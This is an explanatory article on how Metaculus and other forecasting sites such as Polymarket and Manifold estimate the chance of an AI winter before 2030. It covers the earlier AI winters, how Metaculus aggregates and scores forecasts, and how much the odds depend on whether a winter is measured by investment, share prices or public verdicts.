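# Metaculus forecasts of an AI winter before 2030

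## What is an AI winter, and what does a Metaculus probability mean?

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence, and interest in it, fall sharply. Historians usually count two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another from about 1987 to 1993, though some put the end of the second as late as 2000. Both followed years of large promises. Registered users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events for points and, in some tournaments, prizes, have estimated the probability that the present boom will end the same way. Interpreting their forecasts requires some knowledge of the earlier winters and of how Metaculus calculates its probabilities.

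### The two winters

Machine translation lost funding in a similar way before the first AI winter. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. Newspapers wrote about a robot brain, although the demonstration covered only 49 chosen sentences and a vocabulary of 250 words. The US government wanted to read Russian documents quickly, so it funded another decade of work. In 1966 a committee of the National Research Council, known as ALPAC, concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did. The council, which had spent about $20 million by then, ended its support.

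Wider cuts came in the 1970s. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, had funded AI laboratories with few conditions through the 1960s, but the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required it to fund work with a direct military use. DARPA believed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had promised a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot. The system they built understood English only when the words came in a particular order, and in 1974 the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had missed its grand objectives. He argued that its methods worked on toy problems but would be too slow for real ones, where the number of possibilities to search explodes. Large-scale AI research in Britain stopped for a decade, though work continued at a few universities, such as Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex.

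Yet the field kept growing through what were supposedly its darkest years. The historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. He concludes that there was no winter in the 1970s, only cuts at a handful of big laboratories. Even after Carnegie Mellon's contract for speech work ended, commercial speech recognition drew on the project's statistical methods.

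The second winter began in business, where expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, had become popular in the early 1980s. The best known, XCON, saved Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million over six years, and by 1985 companies were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI. Governments invested too. Japan funded its Fifth Generation computer project, and the United States funded DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to produce self-driving vehicles. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran much of this software, collapsed because ordinary workstations had become as fast and cost less. An industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. Expert systems proved expensive to maintain and could make absurd mistakes on unusual inputs, and many customers abandoned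 them. Strategic Computing cancelled new AI spending in 1988, and Japan gave up its project's original goals in the 1990s.

Research also continued during the second winter. Neural networks, out of favour since the late 1960s, had revived in the mid-1980s. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the field's main American conference in 1994, described a computerised reading coach that children liked better than a real teacher. It also described machine translation that worked remarkably well on restricted texts such as company manuals. ALPAC had all but shut down machine translation, but it was giving usable results at about the time the second winter ended.

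### The panel of 1984

The phrase "AI winter" goes back to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in Austin. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the transcript. In it, Roger Schank of Yale called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried that big companies were setting up AI groups with people who had barely trained in the subject, that the groups would disappoint, and that the companies' presidents would then complain to the top of the Defense Department, over the heads of the officials who funded research. Popular histories give a different account, crediting the panelists with describing a chain reaction, modeled on nuclear winter, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders then cut their budgets, and serious research ends.

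Drew McDermott, also of Yale, had opened the session with a worst case set five years ahead, in which Strategic Computing collapses, the Japanese government gets out of computing, every startup fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He thought both this and a milder version were unlikely. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointment leads to cuts, since a buyer who gets something useful, even if it is less than he hoped for, mostly becomes better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the makers of machines and expert systems but thought government funding would hold. When someone in the audience brought up the speech program of the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of a repeat at "nil".

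The Lisp machine market collapsed three years later, and Strategic Computing froze new AI spending the year after that. The panelists had described the danger fairly well, but several of them had still thought it unlikely. This episode is a reason not to rely heavily on insiders' reassurance, though one case can't show that they always underestimate the risk of a crash.

### Money, interest and progress

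An "AI winter" can mean a decline in money, public interest or technical progress, and these don't always decline together. In the 1970s, money fell at the large laboratories while the number of people in the field nearly tripled. Around 1990, the commercial market had collapsed, but researchers were still making advances. When the panel met, money and enthusiasm were near their peak, but Schank complained that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard scientific problems. He also passed on a former student's remark that doomsday had already arrived because the conference had no content.

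Anyone forecasting an AI winter has to choose how to measure it. A fall in venture capital, a fall in the number of conference papers and a stall in what the best systems can do would each count as a winter to some people, and a forecaster could reasonably give the three very different odds.

### How a question becomes a probability

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, which opened in 2015. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023, later updated), a study of exchange-rate forecasts, reports that users had submitted more than ten thousand questions by 2025 and that over half of those had been settled. Staff write many of the questions, but any logged-in user can propose one. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them, sometimes heavily.

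Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how it is settled. Metaculus treats these as binding and the background text above them as context, so a question with "AI winter" in its title can resolve Yes even if historians would not call the events a winter, or No even if they would. "Before 2030" means before midnight UTC on January 1, 2030. Administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the wording doesn't cover what happened. They may also replace a data source that has disappeared with an equivalent. Metaculus warns that a heavy burden of proof makes a No resolution more likely, which matters for any question that requires a collapse to appear in several statistics at once.

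Forecasters enter a probability with a slider and can change it until the question closes. Metaculus combines their answers into the community prediction, the single figure that journalists and researchers usually quote, in a few steps:

1. Keep only the latest standing forecast from each person.
2. Number these from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is n = 1.
3. Give each a weight proportional to e^√n, so that newer forecasts count for more.
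4. Take the weighted median, which is the value at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, reach half of the total.

By default, a forecast also lapses once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed unless the forecaster renews it, and bots' forecasts don't count. Older studies, including the exchange-rate one, often use a different figure called the Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to people with good track records. Metaculus retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

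### One question, five forecasts

In an invented example, five people forecast whether attendance at one large AI conference in 2029 will be less than half its 2026 level. The table lists their forecasts from oldest to newest, with the scores each would earn at a single moment.

| Forecaster | Chance of Yes | Share of weight | Baseline score if No | Baseline score if Yes | Peer score if No | Peer score if Yes |
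|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 9% | +26 | −32 | −33 | +111 |
| Ben | 30% | 14% | +49 | −74 | −13 | +75 |
| Chloe | 20% | 19% | +68 | −132 | +3 | +25 |
| Dev | 5% | 25% | +93 | −332 | +25 | −149 |
| Elif | 10% | 32% | +85 | −232 | +18 | −62 |

Dev's 5%, the lowest forecast, carries a quarter of the weight. Adding the weight of Elif's 10%, the next lowest, brings the total to 57%, which is more than half, so the community prediction is 10%. An ordinary median would be 20% and an average 21%. If Ana returns and enters 40% again, her forecast becomes the newest and the weights shift, so the community prediction doubles to 20% although nobody has changed their mind. The prediction is steadier with more forecasters, because roughly the square root of their number must update to move it much, which is about 20 people on a question with 400. On a question with few forecasters, a small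 movement may reflect only who logged in that week.

Metaculus scores forecasts using the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two main versions. For a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score compares a forecast with a coin flip. It equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and certainty about the right answer would score 100. The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's natural-log score and the average of everyone else's, so Peer scores sum to zero across all participants.

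Both are "proper" scores, meaning that people maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely expects +28 Baseline points from saying 80% and only +21 from saying 90%. Confident forecasts that turn out wrong are penalised heavily, as Dev's −332 shows. If the answer is Yes, Ana loses Baseline points because she gave it less than even odds, but she has the highest Peer score. In tournaments, each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores, and those with a negative sum get nothing.

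### How this differs from a market

On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Metaculus asks forecasters for the probability directly, and nobody stakes money. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus says its forecasters instead get leaderboard places, medals, some cash prizes, and the pleasure of being right about something that other people can use.

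People disagree about whether prediction markets or platforms without money, such as Metaculus, forecast better. Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive, argued in a 2023 statement on Metaculus that large stakes tempt traders to manipulate an outcome rather than predict it, and that platforms without money can outperform markets. The case for markets rests largely on participation. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus argues in a 2026 Asterisk essay, *are prediction markets good for anything*, that more bettors make markets more accurate, and money is an obvious way to attract them. But tying up a stake for years is costly, which discourages traders from betting on distant questions. Metaculus users spend only time and attention, and some of the site's questions run to 2100.

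### Why long questions give weak feedback

A Metaculus probability of 10% means that, if the site is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events it puts at 10% will happen. Its calibration record is good, and its community prediction finished in the 99.5th percentile of the annual ACX forecasting contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. But the contest's questions resolve within about a year. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, an analysis of past forecasts, found that Metaculus forecasts were more accurate when made closer to resolution, both overall and within individual questions. It was unclear whether short-term questions as a group get better forecasts than long-term ones.

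Forecasters on a question that stays open for four years get no score until the end, unless the event comes early. They can watch the community prediction move towards or away from their own, but that only shows them what other people think. Even the final answer is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose Elif said 10%, Chloe said 20%, and the answer is No. The result favours Elif's judgement over Chloe's by only nine to eight, because Elif gave No a 90% chance and Chloe gave it 80%. It would take many such questions to show which of them is better, and the questions would need to be reasonably independent, whereas questions about an AI crash would tend to resolve together, in the same bad year.

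Metaculus averages scores over the whole scheduled life of a question and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. Someone who gave an event 80% from the first day of a four-year question, and saw it happen after one year, would receive a Baseline score of +17 instead of +68. The rule makes sense because a question about a future collapse can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. Without it, people could improve their scores by starting high and lowering their forecasts later. But it also means a small reward for predicting a crash that comes early. On the same four-year question, a forecast lapses after just under five months, so a forecaster who wants to stay in the community prediction throughout has to keep renewing it.

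## What has Metaculus asked about an AI winter, and how have the odds moved?

Metaculus does not appear to have a question worded exactly "AI winter before 2030?", so readers have to infer its forecasters' view from related questions. By April 2025 the site had a similar page, with criteria for an AI "bust or winter". Remmelt (2025), in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, had offered to bet on an AI market crash within a year, at odds that implied a 12.5% chance. He then noticed that this was "far outside of the consensus" on the Metaculus page and wondered whether he should have asked for a bigger payout, so the forecasters there presumably put the chance well below 12.5%. He also thought the page's criteria were much stricter than his own idea of a crash, which would explain part of the gap.

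### The AI winter index

In June 2018, Metaculus opened *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"* (Anthony, 2018), a question about the index's value at the end of 2021. The community prediction from 79 forecasters was −0.632, and the result was −0.5.

The title refers to a formula but doesn't include it, so readers can't tell what those numbers mean. Reading −0.5 as a fall of half, or any value below zero as a winter, would be a guess. The forecasters' error of 0.13 could also be large or small, depending on the index's scale. Forecasters had to predict at least a year ahead, because Metaculus stopped taking predictions on January 1, 2021. It settled the result in February 2022.

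### Money going into AI companies

The October 2022 question *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (Metaculus, 2022) is easier to interpret. By November 2025, 74 people had forecast worldwide investment in several listed years. Their median for 2025 was then $634 billion. For 2032, it was $1.91 trillion in one reading that autumn and $1.94 trillion in another. *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI* (will_aldred and elifland, 2023) is narrower and attracted only 14 forecasters.

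For 2023, Metaculus lists $168.2 billion. Gizmodo (2024), citing Stanford University's annual survey of the field, the AI Index, reported that corporate investment in AI came to $189.2 billion that year. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between 2021 and 2023, so this is roughly $168 billion in 2021 dollars. The match suggests that Metaculus settles the question with Stanford's series, adjusted for inflation.

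If so, the series' exclusions matter. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) describes the series as covering deals that involve privately held AI companies. It excludes publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending on research or infrastructure. The largest technology companies could stop building data centers without directly changing the total, though investors would probably invest less in startups as well.

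The series also fell during a boom. Investment in 2023 was about 20% lower than in 2022, mostly because mergers and acquisitions dropped by 31.2%. It had also fallen in 2022, as Stanford HAI reported in *Corporate investment in AI down for first time in a decade*. Good Judgment Open's *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed* (2023), a question on another forecasting site, used a threshold of $300 billion, and the total was more than $110 billion below it. Two bad years for investment are part of what people mean by a winter, but ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and public interest in AI was soaring, so hardly anyone would call 2023 a winter.

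The Metaculus figures rise almost fourfold between 2023 and 2025, and the median for 2032 implies further growth of about 17% a year. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), in a brief on that year's AI Index, also describes record capital formation. But a median for 2032 gives little information about the years before it, since investment could halve in 2027 and recover by 2032. Half of the probability for 2032 also lies below the median, and some of it may lie far below. Each AI Index covers the previous year, so a collapse in investment in late 2029 would not appear in Stanford's figures until 2030.

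### Share prices

Several Metaculus questions concern the stock market instead. In March 2024, Dumbledores_Army (2024) asked *Will the bubble in the Magnificent Seven pop before 2026?*, referring to Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla. On November 24, 2025, the community prediction was 1%, from 80 forecasters. Only 37 days remained, so the figure mostly reflects how rarely seven huge companies collapse in five weeks and has very little bearing on the years up to 2030.

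The question was still open that November, so no earlier fall had met its criteria, although a commenter on *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* had thought in April 2025 that a crash, loosely defined, might already have happened. The deadline passed without a collapse. On January 11, Fortune (2026) reported that one of the seven companies was approaching $4 trillion in market value and that its shares traded at about 28 times estimated earnings, against a five-year average of 20. This strongly suggests that the answer is No.

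An earlier, short version of the same question, Metaculus' *Will the bubble in the Magnificent Seven pop before March 28, 2025?* (2025), received a much higher forecast of 15% and resolved No. It had 17 forecasters, allowed bots, and accepted forecasts only on a single day in January. The difference between 15% and 1% could come from the date, the crowd or the time remaining, so it does not show that people became less worried about a bubble during 2025.

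By June 2026, Metaculus had a successor question on whether the seven companies' shares would crash before 2027, with a forecast of 25%. Another question put the chance that Nvidia would close below $100 at any point in 2026 at 7.2%. Nvidia's shares had begun the year a little under $190, so they would have had to lose nearly half their value.

An older pair of Nvidia forecasts shows why the written terms matter. Metaculus asked 28 people for the chance that the shares would fall below $250 before the end of 2024, first assuming that a cyberattack involving a language model happened and then assuming that it didn't. They put both at about 1%. In June 2024 Nvidia split each share into ten, which took the quoted price far below $250. Metaculus still resolved the second forecast No, presumably because the terms allowed for splits, and annulled the first because no such attack had occurred.

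The crash questions cover different lengths of time, so their odds are hard to compare directly. One way to compare them is to convert each forecast to an annualized probability, the constant yearly chance that would give the same probability over the whole period. For a probability p over t years, the annualized probability is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t).

| Event | Date of forecast | Time left | Forecasters | Probability | Annualized |
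|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnificent Seven bubble pops before March 28, 2025 | January 20, 2025 | 67 days | 17 | 15% | 59% |
| Magnificent Seven bubble pops before 2026 | November 24, 2025 | 37 days | 80 | 1% | 9% |
| Magnificent Seven shares crash before 2027 | June 2026 | about 6½ months | 37 | 25% | about 41% |
| Nvidia closes below $100 in 2026 | June 2026 | about 6½ months | 791 | 7.2% | about 13% |
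| US stock market falls more than 10% in a week before 2027 | June 2026 | about 6½ months | 44 | 41.5% | about 63% |

On this scale, the jump from 1% to 25% looks much smaller, and the two questions may also define a crash differently. But the conversion magnifies small errors in forecasts that cover short periods. If forecasters had entered 2% instead of 1% in November 2025, the annualized figure would have been 18%.

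The 63% in the last row is suspicious. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has lost more than 10% in a calendar week only about half a dozen times since 1950. A yearly chance of 63% would require very unusual conditions or a loose reading of "week". The question had only 44 forecasters, and the one on a Magnificent Seven crash had 37, so it would be unwise to rely on either. The Nvidia figure comes from many more forecasters, but it concerns only one company's share price.

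### Revenue and stalled progress

In June 2026, the Metaculus community also gave a 70% chance that the two leading AI labs would together exceed $1 trillion in annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) in 2030. If they do, a deep winter just beforehand is hard to imagine. The other 30% also covers outcomes without a winter, such as the labs reaching $900 billion and continuing to grow.

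Only nine people had answered, so a single new forecaster could move the community prediction a long way. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and the newest three of nine hold about 56% of the total. If those three were all 70% or higher, the community prediction would be at least 70% whatever the other six were.

A question based on five scenarios by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes closer to a failure of the technology itself. In July 2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gave "AI-Fizzle" an 11.8% chance. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has an equivalent question, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, which describes this scenario as a future in which AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. Traders there gave it 10%. The other four scenarios range from great advances within a recognisable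 civilisation to human extinction.

The Metaculus version resolves in 2050, so either a fizzle or a winter could easily happen without the other. If funding collapsed in 2028 and recovered in 2033, and AI then transformed the economy, the answer would be one of the other worlds. If progress slowed while companies kept spending heavily for a decade, forecasters who predicted a fizzle could be right even without a winter before 2030.

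### The warnings of autumn 2025

The November 2025 readings followed public alarm about an AI bubble. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025), a post from October 10, described a rapid increase in stories about AI bubbles and even an AI winter. It suggested that the stories were set off by disappointment over OpenAI's GPT-5 and by an MIT study, which claimed that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their investment in AI. The post also noted that the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had both warned about a bubble bursting in the previous few days.

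The MIT figure concerned customers, whose disappointment had helped to end the expert systems boom. But a company can fail to measure a return in one year and still keep buying, especially if it expects the products to improve. The Bank of England and the IMF warned about asset prices, which can fall sharply and recover within months, whereas a winter lasts for years.

Metaculus forecasters almost certainly knew about the warnings of an AI bubble, since the site was displaying headlines about one beside its questions. They still gave the Magnificent Seven a 99% chance of getting through December, and their median forecast for investment in 2032 stayed above $1.9 trillion. These forecasts do not contradict the warnings, which did not predict a crash by New Year. They also do not show how forecasters reacted to the warnings, because both readings of the investment question were taken after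 the warnings began.

### Why an earlier date for AGI is not a low chance of winter

Far more people have forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. About 1,900 have answered Metaculus' question on when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. According to Manifold, the median was May 2033 on December 24, 2025. It was February 2033 in June 2026. By October, the median on Metaculus was November 8, 2030, more than two years earlier. The range containing the middle half of the probability moved from March 2029–June 2041 to March 2028–October 2036. On a separate question with an easier test, the median for a "weakly general" system moved from June 2028 to September 2027.

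Forecasters could still have seen a substantial chance of an AI winter in October, because their median is only the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive. Suppose they saw a 30% chance of a winter before 2030, and that any such winter would delay AGI beyond November 2030. The median would still be November 2030 if they gave AGI a 71% chance of arriving by then without a winter, since 0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5. They could also have seen the same 30% chance of a winter in June, but expected slower progress without one. If any winter would delay AGI that long, the October median only rules out a chance of winter above 50%.

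The assumption that a winter would delay AGI is doubtful. Research kept advancing through the second winter, and technical progress can cause a crash, as it did for Lisp machines. If cheap models caught up with expensive ones, the most heavily funded labs could lose their revenue while AI got better. Faster progress makes some kinds of winter less likely, particularly one caused by stalled technology, but it does much less to prevent one caused by investors paying too much.

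### Shallow forecasts and small crowds

Some experienced forecasters give little weight to Metaculus forecasts on AI. They complain that the site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and that anyone can take part. They suspect that few participants have read even one long specialist report.

The scoring rules partly support this complaint. Since tournament prizes depend on summed Peer scores, someone who spends a minute on each of fifty questions can beat someone who spends an hour on one. Copying the community prediction is a quick way to do this. Copiers raise the number of forecasters without adding information, and they can make a crowd look more confident than its independent members are.

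Spending little time on a forecast probably hurts accuracy more on some questions than on others. Someone forecasting whether Nvidia's share price will halve by December can get a reasonable answer in a minute from past prices and the options market, without any theory of AI. A minute's thought helps much less on AI-Fizzle, where the answer depends on how the technology develops and forecasters won't get a final score until 2050. Metaculus' good record on questions that resolve within about a year is therefore better support for its Nvidia odds than for its forecasts for the next few decades.

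The short Magnificent Seven question resolved No, but that is little evidence for or against the complaint. Most bubbles do not burst in any given ten weeks, so a forecaster could have got the question right without knowing anything about AI. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a high share of right answers means little if the questions were easy, so the only useful test is to compare forecasters with each other.

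Small crowds can produce erratic figures even when the forecasters are careful. In November 2025, 18 people had forecast when Nvidia's market value would pass $10 trillion, and their median was February 2039. In June 2026, there were 26 forecasters and the median was November 2032. The eight newcomers alone could account for most of that shift, because the newest eight of 26 forecasts carry about 66% of the weight. Some of it may also reflect news about Nvidia.

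The number of forecasters behind a figure can also overstate how many people's current forecasts it reflects. The Magnificent Seven question ran for about 22 months, so under Metaculus' default rule a forecast lapsed after roughly two months. A forecast made in 2024 and never updated would not have affected the 1% figure. The investment question, by contrast, runs until 2123, so if the same rule applies, a forecast from 2022 could remain in the community prediction until 2032.

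## How much do the odds depend on the definition?

An AI winter could be defined as a fall in investment, a fall in share prices, a public verdict that a winter has come, or a stall in what AI systems can do. In 2022, private investment in AI fell by more than a quarter, and by October Nvidia's shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. But AI systems were still improving, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Whether a forecast of a winter in 2022 was right would have depended on the definition.

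### Investment

Private investment in AI was $91.9 billion in 2022, 26.7% less than the year before, according to Stanford's AI Index. A question on whether investment would fall that year, or even fall by a fifth, would have resolved Yes. Grunewald (2023), in *The prospect of an AI winter*, gave a winter by 2030 a 5% chance, but required yearly global investment to fall by at least half.

A 50% drawdown, meaning a fall by half from a peak to a later low, is easier or harder to reach depending on when the peak comes. Much of the money now goes through the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers. The investment company Vanguard tracks their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

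| Peak year | Capital expenditure | After a 50% fall | Compared with earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | $121 billion | between 2020 and 2021 |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $208 billion | between 2023 and 2024 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $777 billion | $389 billion | just below 2025 |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | about $550 billion | between 2025 and 2026 |

The series covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and its figures from 2026 on are analysts' consensus forecasts (Baynes 2026, *Economics and markets*). S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the same totals, with $1.1 trillion over the past five years and another $5.3 trillion by 2030. The 2026 forecast also looks about right. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $515 billion in the first nine months and expect to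 spend $720–740 billion for the full year.

If spending halved after 2026, it would drop slightly below its 2025 level. If it halved after 2027, the companies would still be spending about a third more than in 2025, though suppliers who had built factories for a trillion-dollar market would call the halving a disaster. Spending would have to fall 62% from its 2027 level to return to its 2025 level.

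A test that counts any yearly fall has the opposite problem. The five companies' spending fell 3% just as the boom was starting, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023. Analysts also expect it to fall from about $1.2 trillion in 2028 to $1.1 trillion in 2029. The test would count that decline as a winter before 2030, even though spending would be fairly steady and still enormous.

Yearly totals can also understate a collapse late in the year. Suppose the companies spend $275 billion a quarter until the middle of 2029 and then cut to $110 billion. Quarterly spending would fall by 60%, but the total for 2029 would be $770 billion, 30% less than a full year at the old pace. Reported spending can also fall while building continues. Fitzgerald notes that Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the facilities starting in 2028 and 2029. Much of the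 projects' $41 billion cost may therefore never appear in Meta's capital expenditure.

FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026), a forecast that an AI system generated in mid-August, gave a 13% chance of a pullback by the end of the year. The criteria offered several routes to a Yes:

- total spending falls for two quarters in a row
- at least two companies cut their spending guidance by 15% or more
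- the financial press broadly agrees that companies are pulling back
- companies delay or cancel three or more very large projects

Slower growth did not count. By August the first route was no longer possible, because the companies would not report their fourth-quarter spending until 2027. Much of the 13% came from the last route, and reflected the chance that a judge would read the rules literally. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had abandoned data centers because of local opposition, and such a judge could have counted that as a pullback even while spending was still rising.

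The October results made a real pullback in 2026 look even less likely. Quarterly spending at Fitzgerald's four companies rose 22% to more than $210 billion. Only Microsoft cut its guidance, from $175 billion to $170 billion, and it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other firms.

### Share prices

Share prices are easier to check than investment, and the best-known market on an AI crash relies on them heavily. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* resolves Yes if at least three of these six events happen:

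- Nvidia closes 50% below its all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund that holds semiconductor shares, closes 40% below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip stays at $1.00 or less for five days in a row.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro, all suppliers of AI hardware, closes 50% below its all-time high.

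The events must occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which is ambiguous. It could mean that all three must happen within a single 90-day window, that they must happen in the last 90 days before the deadline, or even that events shortly after the deadline count. A crash in the spring of 2026 that had reversed by September would be enough on the first reading but not on the second.

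Henrikh (2026), in *Is AI a bubble?*, takes the first reading and argues that three such events would amount to a "cascading systemic collapse", so low odds don't show that traders think AI companies are fairly valued. That conclusion is right, but the test is less extreme than Henrikh's description suggests. Three of the six events are falls in chip shares, which tend to happen together. In October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Nvidia was down by about two-thirds, SOXX by more than 40%, and both TSMC and ASML by more than half. Those falls would have been enough for the question to resolve Yes.

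One of the conditions may already have been met when the market opened in November 2025, because Super Micro's shares had by then fallen by more than half from their March 2024 peak. According to a summary Polymarket displayed in May, none of the conditions had been met, so traders may have assumed that only a new fall would count. Two other conditions could be met without a winter. A rival could buy OpenAI during a boom, and H100 rents could collapse because newer chips are better.

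Manifold, the play-money site, has both looser and stricter share-price tests. *AI bubble pops in 2026?* requires a sustained fall of 20% in the Magnificent Seven within three months, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 that major financial media attribute to an AI bubble. Traders gave it a 25% chance in late March 2026. *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* requires a fund that holds the same seven companies to lose 35% within ten trading days. In early May, traders gave that a 20% chance by the end of 2026 and a 41% chance by the end of 2027.

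A 35% fall in ten trading days would be extraordinary. The Nasdaq Composite lost about 27% in the ten trading days to April 14, 2000, the steepest part of the dot-com crash. The S&P 500 lost a little over 31% in the ten that ended with the crash of October 19, 1987. Neither fall would have been large enough to count. Seven companies swing more than a broad index, but a 20% chance of a fall worse than both within eight months still looks much too high. The traders seem to have responded more to the words "AI bubble pop" than to the terms.

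The creator had first proposed a 20% fall but raised the threshold after traders complained that 20% was too small. One of these traders also objected to the ten-day limit, because the Nasdaq fell over a long period after 2000 and took about 15 years to recover fully. The creator replied that a pop is a quick fall and that what happens during the rest of a bubble was of no interest. That is a reasonable choice for a market about bubbles, but it doesn't require the decline to last, as an AI winter would.

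### Verdicts

Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* resolves yes only if three leading AI companies' shares stay at least 30% below their peaks for three months, or AI venture funding and valuations fall for two quarters. Three major financial news outlets must also call this an AI crash or something equivalent, and blame it mainly on AI. Traders put the chance at 39% in April 2026.

The verdict should exclude years like 2022, when rising interest rates hurt technology shares in general. But it makes the outcome depend heavily on journalists. One trader was nervous about betting No because a few newspapers might declare that the bubble had burst after a brief scare, like the one in January 2025, when a cheap model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek sent Nvidia's shares down. The creator then specified how long a fall must last, which addresses most of that worry.

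A question that depends only on whether someone declares an AI winter can resolve Yes without any decline in the field. In September 2024, Manifold traders gave a 65% chance that at least one of several named AI researchers would claim before 2030 that the field was in a winter, and a 42% chance that this would happen before 2028. Both figures appeared among the related questions beside Manifold's *Which of the following AI pundits will publicly recant the belief*.

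The 65% is the closest thing on these sites to a direct forecast of a winter before 2030, but the question resolves yes if just one listed researcher claims there is a winter. If the list had ten names, each with an independent 10% chance of making the claim, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9^10, which is also 65%. Traders could therefore have arrived at 65% while thinking that each person on the list would probably not claim a winter.

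Manifold's *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* depends on whether economists will generally agree that markets significantly overvalued AI companies at some point in the decade. They could agree on that after a mild correction. The odds were 72% in December 2025, when Manifold listed the question beside one on whether another AI winter was about to begin in 2025, at 6%. By April 2026, the odds of a bubble had fallen to 65%. One commenter on the bubble question put the chance of a general AI bubble at 15% or less but didn't want to lock up funds for five years, so the odds may be too high partly because skeptics would rather bet elsewhere.

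*Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests stricter tests for whether a bubble has popped. Five leading newspapers would all have to say it had, or at least 90% of financial experts in a credible survey would. These tests would be harder to meet by accident, but they would probably be met too late to serve as a warning.

### Odds with different deadlines

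Polymarket's prices show why odds need adjusting for the time left. On May 14, 2026, with 231 days left in the year, traders gave a 23% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year. On August 23, with 130 days left, they gave 12%. The annualized probability fell less, from about 34% to 30%. At the yearly rate implied in May, the August price would have been about 14%, so roughly nine of the eleven points came off because less time remained, not because traders had become more confident.

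The price had fallen to 6% by October 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). At the May rate, it would have been 9%, so traders had probably become somewhat less worried.

| Test | Date of odds | Deadline | Odds | Annualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: three of six events | May 14, 2026 | end of 2026 | 23% | 34% |
| Polymarket: same | August 23, 2026 | end of 2026 | 12% | 30% |
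| Polymarket: same | October 10, 2026 | end of 2026 | 6% | 24% |
| Manifold: 20% fall in the Magnificent Seven, or 15% in the Nasdaq-100 blamed on AI | March 25, 2026 | end of 2026 | 25% | 31% |
| Manifold: 35% fall in ten trading days | May 9, 2026 | end of 2026 | 20% | 29% |
| Manifold: same | May 9, 2026 | end of 2027 | 41% | 27% |
| Manifold: lasting fall and news outlets' verdict | April 19, 2026 | end of 2027 | 39% | 25% |
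| Manifold: a named researcher claims a winter | September 20, 2024 | end of 2029 | 65% | 18% |

The raw odds range from 6% to 65%. When they are annualized, every test that involves a crash is between 24% and 34%, and the test based on researchers' verdict goes from the highest odds to the lowest. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the different deadlines. The definitions should matter more than these odds suggest, since a 20% fall is much more common than a 35% fall in two weeks.

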